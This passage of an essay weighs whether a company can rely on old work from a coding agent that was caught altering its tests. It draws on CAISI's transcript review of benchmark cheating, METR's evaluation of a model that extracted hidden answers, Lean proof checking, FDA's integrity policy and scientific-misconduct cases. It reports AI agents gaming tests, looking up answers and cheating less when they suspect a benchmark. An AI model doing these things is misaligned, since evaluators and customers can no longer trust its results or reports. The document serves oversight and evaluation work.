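
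By the same arithmetic, one tainted repair in a lightly sampled group can change the estimate a lot. Each of the 20 old repairs in the sample represents 20 repairs, so finding one tainted repair among them would double the estimated number of tainted repairs from 20 to 40. Finding none is only mildly reassuring, since 20 clean checks rule out only rates above about 14%. The main reason to trust the older group is that the agent lacked permission to edit the tests, and the sample is a modest check on that reasoning.

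### Rerunning old tasks

If the developer still offers the same model version, the company can also estimate how often the model cheats by giving it old tasks again. The engineers restore each task's original files, instructions and permissions, then see whether the model cheats. They need many different tasks, drawn at random, because rerunning one task many times, as investigators do to find the cause of an act, wouldn't show the rate across all the model's work.

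Suppose the version always cheats on 5% of tasks and never on the others. Engineers who rerun five tasks ten times each have a 77% chance of seeing no cheating, compared with 8% if they rerun 50 tasks once each. Real cheating can be almost this concentrated. In CAISI's internal set of 15 hacking tasks, several models found the same loopholes in a few tasks.

Scoring the reruns can take little effort. The engineers can keep a clean copy of the tests where the agent can't reach it, along with some new tests that use different values. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests hidden tests like these to catch programs that contain only the answers to the visible ones.

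Rerunning a task gives direct evidence of how often that version of the agent cheats on it, but only indirect evidence of whether it cheated on the original repair. If the agent cheats in eight of ten reruns, the original repair probably involved cheating too, and the engineers should inspect it soon. Even if it cheats in none of the ten, its cheating rate could still be as high as 26%, so the original repair could still involve cheating.

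Reruns may also understate the rate of cheating if the agent recognises them as tests, since Claude Fable 5.2 took far fewer shortcuts when its prompt mentioned a benchmark. The company can check for this by comparing the reruns with its random sample of old repairs. If the agent cheats in 1% of reruns but 5% of the old repairs are tainted, either the engineers failed to restore the original conditions or the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. The old repairs are the better guide because the agent can't change them in response to the review.

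### How CAISI searched its old transcripts

CAISI reviewed its past evaluations to find out how often models had cheated. It had many transcripts collected for other purposes, covering different models and different numbers of attempts on different benchmarks. Reading every transcript by hand would have been infeasible, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faces the same difficulty, since many of its transcripts contain the equivalent of dozens of pages of text. Its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 transcripts.

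CAISI therefore gave its transcripts to AI reviewers. With each transcript, a reviewer received the original score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The list included examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and a general category for any other cheating. The reviewer named any cheating it found, rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and cited the relevant messages so that a person could find them. CAISI averaged the confidence ratings of three reviewers and reported cases with an average of 5 or more.

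CAISI's staff first set the AI reviewers to flag too much, for instance every use of the internet. Staff could remove false alarms later, but a reviewer that flagged too little might have missed a whole type of cheating. They read the flagged transcripts, tightened the instructions where the AI reviewers disagreed, and kept their own verdicts to test later versions of the tool. For the final results, people checked every reported case of successful cheating.

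| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of runs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 software repairs) | Read a later version of the program | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 software repairs) | Removed checks or wrote code only for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks, internal version) | Overwhelmed the server instead of using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

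The averages hide large differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had one run per task from each of five models, or 2,490 runs in all. It found two successes in which o3 had read later code and five in which o4-mini had gamed the tests. The other three models had no confirmed successes of either kind. o4-mini therefore gamed the tests in about 1% of its runs, five times the average for all five models.

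A random sample of 299 of those 2,490 transcripts would have had a 41% chance of including none of the seven successful cases. CAISI also warns that spot-checks may not catch infrequent behaviour. An automated search of all the outputs is better for finding rare cheating, provided that the reviewers can recognise it.

However, a search may miss cases, so it can't give an upper limit on the number of tainted repairs unless the software company also checks a random sample of what the search did not flag. Suppose a monitor flags 30 of 879 unchecked repairs and engineers confirm that 12 are tainted. They then check 100 of the 849 unflagged repairs thoroughly and find one more. That suggests the monitor missed eight or nine, so there are about 20 tainted repairs altogether and the monitor caught roughly 60% of them. This estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only one case, but the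 company can put an upper limit of about 40 on the number missed.

CAISI's search also revealed that it had never told the models not to look up walkthroughs for Cybench, so some of what it counted as cheating may have been an honest mistake. It has since written clearer rules and taken its coding tests offline. The clearer rules reduced false alarms from the AI reviewers, which suggests that the company should establish what its agent was allowed to do before it searches old transcripts for violations.

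CAISI suggests that evaluators discard runs affected by cheating if violations are rare. If violations are common, evaluators can add a check to the scoring that fails such runs automatically. Both options depend on having kept the transcripts. The SWE-bench project publishes records of the runs behind its leaderboard, so when people discovered that models could find future fixes in a program's history, others could work out how much this had affected the rankings.

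### An honest error in 722 manuscripts

Sampling works differently when the fault is an error with no sign of cheating. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) had broken an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised another 14, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

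The sign error is evidence about the model's accuracy, not its honesty, and reviewers could trace its effects from one paper to those that depended on it. By contrast, an altered test gives the company reason to suspect unrelated repairs, because the agent may have been willing to cheat on those too.

The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three of 722 manuscripts) is not an estimate of how many are wrong, because nobody drew the three at random and a single error caused all three to fail. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's notes, according to which the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and "some of the unformalized results could have issues". To estimate the error rate, mathematicians could check 59 papers chosen at random. If they found no serious errors, they could rule out a rate above about 5% with 95% confidence.

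For many of the papers, a computer can do part of this work. About 45% came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language. None of the three withdrawn papers had such code. This is only weak evidence that Lean helps, since a single error in a randomly chosen paper would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without code, even if the code made no difference.

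The better argument for Lean is that a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and a few basic assumptions. If a wrong sign breaks a step, the proof fails. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or why, so a checked proof is the strongest kind of verified output.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A checked proof shows that a particular statement is true, but that statement may not be the one people had in mind. The Xena blog illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The blog gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like the theorem but allows a, b and c to be zero. The coded statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though nobody could prove it.

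A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof will pass. For example, any claim about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is true, because there are no such numbers. If a definition accidentally described an empty collection like this, Lean would accept a proof from which mathematicians learned nothing.

The code may also prove less than the paper does. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the code covers only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could have assumed the main result had been checked.

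An expert can compare the statement of a short theorem with the paper in minutes, but other theorems depend on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones carefully. Xena considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, since a badly wrong statement would probably have been impossible to prove. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean proofs, also warns that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the original ones.

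The check can also fail if the proof's author interferes with it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. It recommends checking them with a tool called *comparator*. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, and the AI system then supplies a proof. The tool checks that the AI system has not changed the statement or any definition behind it, that the proof uses no unapproved assumptions, and that the kernel accepts it. In its strictest setting, it also runs several independently written kernels, in case one has a bug. The trusted statement or the tool itself can still be wrong.

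Independent checking can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a much larger machine. Xena notes that nobody has yet systematically carried out all the recommended checks on the OpenAI collection, but sees no reason to expect that any will fail.

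These checks change what a reviewer needs to sample. If a paper has a complete Lean proof, reviewers can rerun the check and spend their time on whether the statement is right, but otherwise they have to read the argument. The software company can divide its old repairs in a similar way. If it still has the tests from before the agent touched them, it can rerun them all automatically and find every repair that passed only because the agent had altered its test. The engineers could then use their random sample to look for faults that the original tests would not detect.

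## When to keep, discount or discard work that cannot be rechecked

Some of the agent's old work cannot be rechecked. The company may have lost the original tests for a repair, or the repair may depend on an outside service that no longer exists. A data analysis may have used customer records that the company has since deleted. Engineers could recheck other outputs, but it would take more effort than the outputs are worth. The company still has to decide whether to keep using this work.

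### A rule for relying on doubtful work

Let V be what the company gains by keeping an output instead of discarding it, if the output is sound. For a repair, V is mostly the cost of having an engineer do the job again. Let L be what the company loses by keeping the output if it is tainted, and let p be the probability that it is tainted. The average value of keeping it is

(1 − p) × V − p × L

which is above zero only if

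p < V ÷ (V + L)

Suppose a repair has a 2% chance of being tainted and is worth $1,000 if it is sound. If a tainted repair would cost the company $20,000, the highest acceptable chance of taint is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. The company should keep the repair, which is worth $580 on average. If a tainted repair would cost $100,000, the highest acceptable chance falls to about 1%. Keeping the repair would then lose $1,020 on average, so the company should discard it, even though the evidence about the agent is the same.

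The look-back put the chance of taint at about 0.4% for the old version's unchecked repairs and 5% for the new version's. With some invented stakes, the rule gives these decisions for repairs that nobody can recheck:

| Repair | Chance of taint | L ÷ V | Highest acceptable chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, page layout | 0.4% | 20 | 4.8% | Keep |
| Old version, payments | 0.4% | 500 | 0.2% | Discard |
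| New version, internal tool | 5% | 5 | 16.7% | Keep |
| New version, customer feature | 5% | 20 | 4.8% | Discard, narrowly |
| New version, passwords | 5% | 100 | 1.0% | Discard |

The company should use its best estimate of p here, not the upper limit from a sample. Sixty clean checks of the old version's repairs could rule out only rates above about 5%, but if the company used 5% as its estimate, it would throw away page layouts that are almost certainly sound. It should also reduce L to account for tainted outputs that do no harm, such as a copied repair that works.

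If a recheck is possible, the company can use the same quantities to decide how much to pay for it. A reliable recheck lets the company keep the output if it is sound and discard it if it is tainted. The company should pay for the recheck only if its cost is less than both pL, the expected loss from keeping the output unchecked, and (1 − p)V, the expected value lost by discarding it unchecked. For the repair with a 2% chance of taint, a recheck is worth up to $400 if L is $20,000, and up to $980 if L is $100,000.

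Rechecking is worth most when p is close to the highest acceptable value, because keeping and discarding are then almost equally good. A less reliable recheck is worth less. If engineers would catch only 60% of tainted repairs, the most the company should pay for rechecking in the $100,000 case falls from $980 to $180, because it would still keep some expensive faults.

The rule applies to one output at a time, which can mislead the company in two ways. Rechecking one repair may reveal a cause that affected many others, so it can be worth more than the formula implies. Losses can also arrive together. A company that could survive one faulty payment repair but not a hundred should set a lower maximum for p than the formula gives if a single cause could have affected them all.

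### Using work at a discount

The company can sometimes keep an output but rely on it less. It could move a doubtful repair from the payment system to an internal tool, or add an alarm that would reveal a fault early. Either step reduces L, which raises the acceptable chance of taint. A researcher could use one of the agent's literature summaries as a list of papers to read, without trusting its account of them.

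For a data analysis, the discount is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the agent reported that a new feature had increased sales. An honest analysis would report this 80% of the time if it were true and 8% of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 10. A dishonest analysis would report it either way. If there is a 20% chance that the agent cheated, the ratio becomes

(0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2) ≈ 3.2

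Even a 5% chance of cheating would reduce it to about 6.4. The report is still evidence that the feature worked, but the company should require more support from other sources before acting on it.

### Three answers from one evaluation

How an evaluator treats doubtful results can matter more than anything else in the calculation. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. The model often cheated. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

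| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have done those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out would be fair only if the model had cheated on a typical mixture of tasks, but excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

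METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It instead judged the model's ability from the long-term trend in AI progress and from benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Because OpenAI developed the model, its scores were less independent than METR's own tests would have been.

A customer in this position should check whether its decision depends on the treatment. Someone who needs an agent for two-hour tasks can ignore the disagreement, because even the lowest interval starts at five hours. For fifty-hour tasks, the decision does depend on the treatment, so the customer needs new tests that the model cannot cheat on.

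### Making the firm prove its data

The decision rule needs a value for p, and after a fraud there may be no good way to estimate one. Some institutions respond by shifting the burden of proof. The Massachusetts court did this for Dookhan's drug certificates, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does it for companies seeking approval for medicines and other products.

FDA adopted its policy after a scandal over generic drugs. Four FDA employees had accepted illegal payments from drug companies, and eleven companies had falsified data, according to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991). FDA usually invokes the policy when it finds "a pattern or practice" of misconduct that casts serious doubt on a company's data. Under FDA's staff instructions, *Application Integrity Policy*, a pattern requires more than one instance,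 but a practice can be a single act or process. FDA does not have to prove intent, because repeated careless errors also make data unreliable.

Once FDA invokes the policy, it suspends scientific review of the affected applications while it investigates whether their data are valid. The suspension can cover one, several or all of a company's applications. If FDA finds fraudulent data in an application, it ordinarily refuses or withdraws approval, even if the company offers to replace them with better data. The company must then submit a new application, and its chief executive or an equivalent official must certify that it is accurate.

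The FDA can make exceptions for products that patients badly need, including those with only one supplier. V in the decision rule is unusually high for these products, so they may be worth reviewing despite the doubt.

To have the policy lifted, a company must let a qualified outside consultant search for every wrongful act, to supplement FDA's own investigation. It must also remove the people involved from any authority over FDA matters and carry out a plan to prevent further misconduct. FDA then inspects the company again. It lifts the policy from all affected applications together, so the company cannot have it lifted for its most profitable product first.

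Some commenters on the draft policy argued that FDA should suspend only applications directly linked to the misconduct. FDA replied that every company caught making illegal payments to FDA employees had also submitted fraudulent applications. It added that when it had found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it had usually found them in others after investigating further. FDA would still limit its inquiry if one person was wholly responsible and could have affected only a few applications.

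That experience is good evidence that fraud spread within those companies, but investigators there were already following suspicions. Further fraud would probably be less common among companies where someone had found one problem by chance. A software company should therefore not infer from FDA's suspects, most of which had committed further fraud, that most of its agents' other work is bad.

#### Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib

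Ranbaxy was a large Indian maker of generic drugs. FDA sent it a warning letter about its Paonta Sahib plant in 2006 and blocked imports from that plant and another in September 2008, according to the timeline in FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*. In February 2009, FDA invoked the Application Integrity Policy against Paonta Sahib. Karst (2009), in *Ranbaxy’s Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility*, quotes the letter in which FDA accused the company of submitting untrue statements about matters such as stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps its quality.

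FDA suspended its review of every application that contained data from Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant, but not of the company's other applications. The suspension depended on where the data came from, regardless of where the drug was made. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Takes Regulatory Action against Ranbaxy India Plant* (2009) lists certain drugs made in the United States among those affected, because their applications had relied on data from the plant.

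FDA imposed the suspension because it could no longer rely on the documents that were supposed to show the drugs were good. Rediff reported at the time that FDA had no evidence that the drugs failed its quality specifications, and had identified no health risks from the Ranbaxy products then on sale.

In 2012, Ranbaxy accepted a court order to bring in an outside expert, audit its data and withdraw applications based on falsified data, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. In 2013 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $500 million. Its plant was still on FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* when the list was revised in December 2021, nearly 13 years after the suspension began. The list's history shows that other companies came off sooner, Diagnostic Products Corporation after about 18 months and Applied Biotech after just over five years.

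The software company could apply a version of this policy to its agent. It would stop accepting the agent's unchecked work in the affected area, then require evidence before relying on old repairs again. Engineers or an outside evaluator would have to conduct the review, because the agent could not review its own work. The developer might be able to supply the rest of the evidence, such as an explanation of the cause and tests showing that a new version no longer cheats. Those tests could justify using the new version, but they would not make the old repairs reliable.

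### The earlier papers of a fraudulent author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, has a similar rule for scientists. According to its *Scientific Misconduct*, after a fraudulent paper, the validity of its author's earlier work "cannot be assumed". An editor can ask the author's institution to confirm that the earlier work is valid, or can retract it. If neither happens, the editor may publish a notice warning readers that its validity is uncertain. These options correspond to rechecking, discarding and discounting.

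*Research Misconduct, Retraction, and Cleansing the Medical Literature* (Sox and Rennie, 2006) recommends treating every article by an author who has fabricated research as suspect until someone shows otherwise. The rule is strict because confessions are usually incomplete. The paper discusses Eric Poehlman, a medical researcher who had fabricated research in ten articles. He had 204 publications in a major medical index, so the other 194 remained in doubt.

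Investigators at the University of Vermont often could not find Poehlman's original data because he had given his colleagues finished results instead of raw measurements. They asked his co-authors whether he could have accessed the raw data for each paper. A co-author who was confident that Poehlman could not have altered the data could take responsibility for the paper. The other papers were either certainly tainted or uncertain. The software company can sort the work it cannot recheck the same way, by asking whether the agent could have altered the evidence behind each output.

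In an earlier case, Robert Slutsky of the University of California, San Diego, had published 137 papers with 93 co-authors when someone noticed anomalies in a few of them. A university committee classified 77 of the papers as valid, 48 as questionable and 12 as fraudulent. Discarding all 137 would have meant losing at least 77 valid papers to remove 12 fraudulent ones.

The 48 questionable papers are the hard cases. Among the 89 papers that the committee could classify, about 13% were fraudulent. If the same proportion applied to the questionable papers, a reader should rely on one only if L is less than about 6.4 times V. Citing it as background might meet that condition, but choosing a patient's treatment based on it would not. The true proportion among the questionable papers is probably higher, since honest papers are easier to clear.

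Anyone who decides to discard work also has to tell the people who use it. Sox and Rennie found that other researchers had cited one of Poehlman's papers 16 times since the journal retracted it. The software company would have to trace which later programs and reports depend on a discarded output, because labelling the original file would not remove the output from them.

### "False in one thing, false in everything"

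American courts still use the maxim that one lie discredits everything, but they mostly let jurors decide whether to apply it. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Credibility of Witnesses*, updated in August 2026, jurors who decide that a witness deliberately lied about something important may disbelieve everything the witness said or accept the parts they think are true. A standard New York instruction, reproduced in Just Security's *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), gives jurors the same choice.

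New Mexico's official jury instructions include a similar text, published on NMOneSource as *Witness willfully false may be disregarded*, but with a note that judges should not give any instruction on the subject. India's Supreme Court has rejected the maxim. In *Raja @ Rajinder v. State of Haryana*, it told courts to make every attempt to separate truth from falsehood, and to discard all of a witness's evidence only if the two cannot be separated.

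American judges have disagreed about the maxim in asylum cases, where an applicant's own account may be almost the only evidence. Posner (2007), in *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*, called the maxim "discredited". An immigration judge had disbelieved a man from Cameroon, partly because two of his documents contained the same misspelling, "die heart" for "diehard", which the judge took as a sign of forgery. Posner pointed out that this spelling is a common variant in Cameroonian English. He also faulted the judge for failing to separate important lies from innocent mistakes and trivial inconsistencies. He ordered a new hearing rather than just a fresh look at the evidence, because the judge's questioning had made the first hearing unreliable.

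Bea (2013), in *Li v. Holder*, defended the maxim for lies that are deliberate and important. Enying Li had sought asylum on two grounds, religious persecution and a forced abortion. She contradicted herself about when she obtained her passport and how long she had attended a church, and the immigration authorities disbelieved both claims. Bea upheld their decision because the same person had testified to both. Judge Morgan Christen dissented, arguing that contradictions in one claim should not count against a separate claim unless they went to the heart of it.

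Posner and Bea disagree less than they seem to. Posner was concerned that the immigration judge had not established a deliberate lie, while Bea assumed there was one and asked how far its effects should extend. A company that finds an altered test has to decide both whether the alteration was deliberate and how much other work it should call into question.

Courts also limit how far a proven lie discredits other evidence. In *Jalloh v. Gonzales*, an appeals court held that false evidence counts against all other evidence that relies on the applicant's credibility. But a US Department of Justice text notes that this rule does not cover independently corroborated evidence, or claims based on a provable fact, such as having two children. The same reasoning supports keeping the outputs the company has verified.

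If nobody can separate true from false, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Verdictum's *If Separation Of Truth From Falsehood Is Impossible, There Can't Be Conviction* reports that India's Supreme Court acquitted a man of murder because truth could not be separated from falsehood in the testimony. The court did not have to find that the testimony was false, since the law treats a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal. The software company has no such general principle, so it has to compare L with V for each use of the agent's work.

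### How scientists respond in practice

*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) measured how scientists treat a discredited author's earlier work in practice. The study compared 376 researchers at US medical schools who had had a paper retracted with 759 others who had published next to a retracted paper in the same journal issue. It counted how often other scientists cited each group's older, unretracted papers before and after the retraction.

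The older papers were already finished, so the retraction could not have changed their quality. But it might have made scientists abandon the whole topic, which could be mistaken for distrust of the author. The researchers therefore excluded older papers from the same narrow field as the retracted one. They also excluded self-citations.

After a retraction, citations to the author's older papers fell by an average of 10.7% a year relative to the comparison group. The fall was 17.6% if the retraction was for misconduct and 8.2% if it was for an honest mistake, such as a contaminated sample. The effect seemed to last, and it grew over time.

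Azoulay and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian model in which readers do not know whether a scientist is reliable. Suppose readers think there is a 90% chance that the scientist is. If unreliable scientists have twice as many retractions for honest mistakes as reliable ones, one such retraction lowers that chance to 82%. If they have six times as many retractions for misconduct, one of those lowers it to 60%. It therefore makes sense for readers to lose more trust after misconduct than after a mistake, if misconduct is the better indicator of an unreliable scientist.

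One result does not fit the model well. Citations fell most for eminent scientists involved in misconduct, by about 17%, compared with 8% to 10% for the other combinations of status and cause. If misconduct were an especially good sign of unreliability, it should have accounted for a smaller share of retractions among eminent scientists than among the rest, but the shares were similar, at 38% and 42%. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that readers may have overreacted, or that famous scandals reached more people. Scientists may also have been punishing the misconduct to deter others.

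On average, scientists discount the earlier work much more often than they discard it. This does not show that a discount of about 18% is correct, or that each reader applies one. Some may stop citing an author altogether while many others never hear of the retraction. Investigators had clearly singled out only 24 of the 376 researchers for blame, so readers often had reason to suspect a colleague instead. The company knows exactly which agent altered its test, so it has reason to respond more strongly.

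### Whether severity discourages disclosure

A rule that voids all past work once cheating is discovered gives people a reason to avoid discovering it. A commenter on FDA's draft policy objected that it gave an applicant no incentive to come forward if the applicant found fraud in its own data and thought FDA was unlikely to notice. The commenter contrasted this with a US Department of Defense programme that counted voluntary disclosure in a company's favour.

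A simple example shows the strength of the argument. Suppose the agent's developer finds that its model has cheated in customers' work, and thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone else will find out. If all the work becomes void either way, at a cost of $1 million, disclosure costs the developer $1 million and silence costs $100,000 on average. In general, disclosure pays only if

cost of disclosing < chance of being caught × cost of being caught

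A developer that expects disclosure to hurt it has less reason to look for cheating. METR treated OpenAI's willingness to share internal incidents as reassuring, but a developer would probably share fewer of them if each one led people to discard all of a model's past work.

The reply is that leniency rewards concealment. If the company rechecked only the repairs in which somebody found cheating, the developer would keep its payment for every tainted repair that went undetected. Bea similarly argued that if a lie in one asylum claim could never count against another, applicants would have reason to make as many claims as possible, hoping that at least one would go uncontradicted.

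FDA agreed that incentives to disclose were important but said they belonged in its policy on civil and criminal penalties. The Application Integrity Policy concerned the reliability of data, and a company's admission of fraud does not make its fraudulent data more reliable. FDA therefore declined to make a general exception for companies that cooperated, although it expected cooperation to help them establish their credibility.

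Separating checks from punishment is sensible but does not fully answer the objection. A company that cannot get a drug approved for five years loses heavily, whether or not the FDA calls the delay a penalty. For disclosure to be worthwhile, the burden of checking has to be light enough, or the consequences of being caught severe enough.

Suppose a developer that discloses the problem pays only for the rechecks, which cost $200,000, while one caught hiding it loses $3 million. With a 10% chance of being caught, silence would cost $300,000 on average, so disclosure would be cheaper. Random checks of old work would strengthen the incentive to disclose by raising the chance of being caught. The company could write these terms into its contract with the developer before anything goes wrong.

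Good records should also limit how much work falls under suspicion. If the developer discloses a problem with full transcripts and the dates when it could have occurred, engineers may be able to clear most of the old repairs quickly. If the developer has deleted the records, the company should treat the affected repairs as suspect. The developer benefits from disclosing early and keeping good logs, but the company does not have to accept any repair on weaker evidence.

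The same incentives apply inside the company. An engineer who notices an altered test may hesitate to report it if doing so will create months of extra work for colleagues and bring blame on whoever approved the repair. But discarding the work of a model with fixed weights will not make the model more honest, so any penalties and rewards should be for the people who train it, monitor it and decide what to report.
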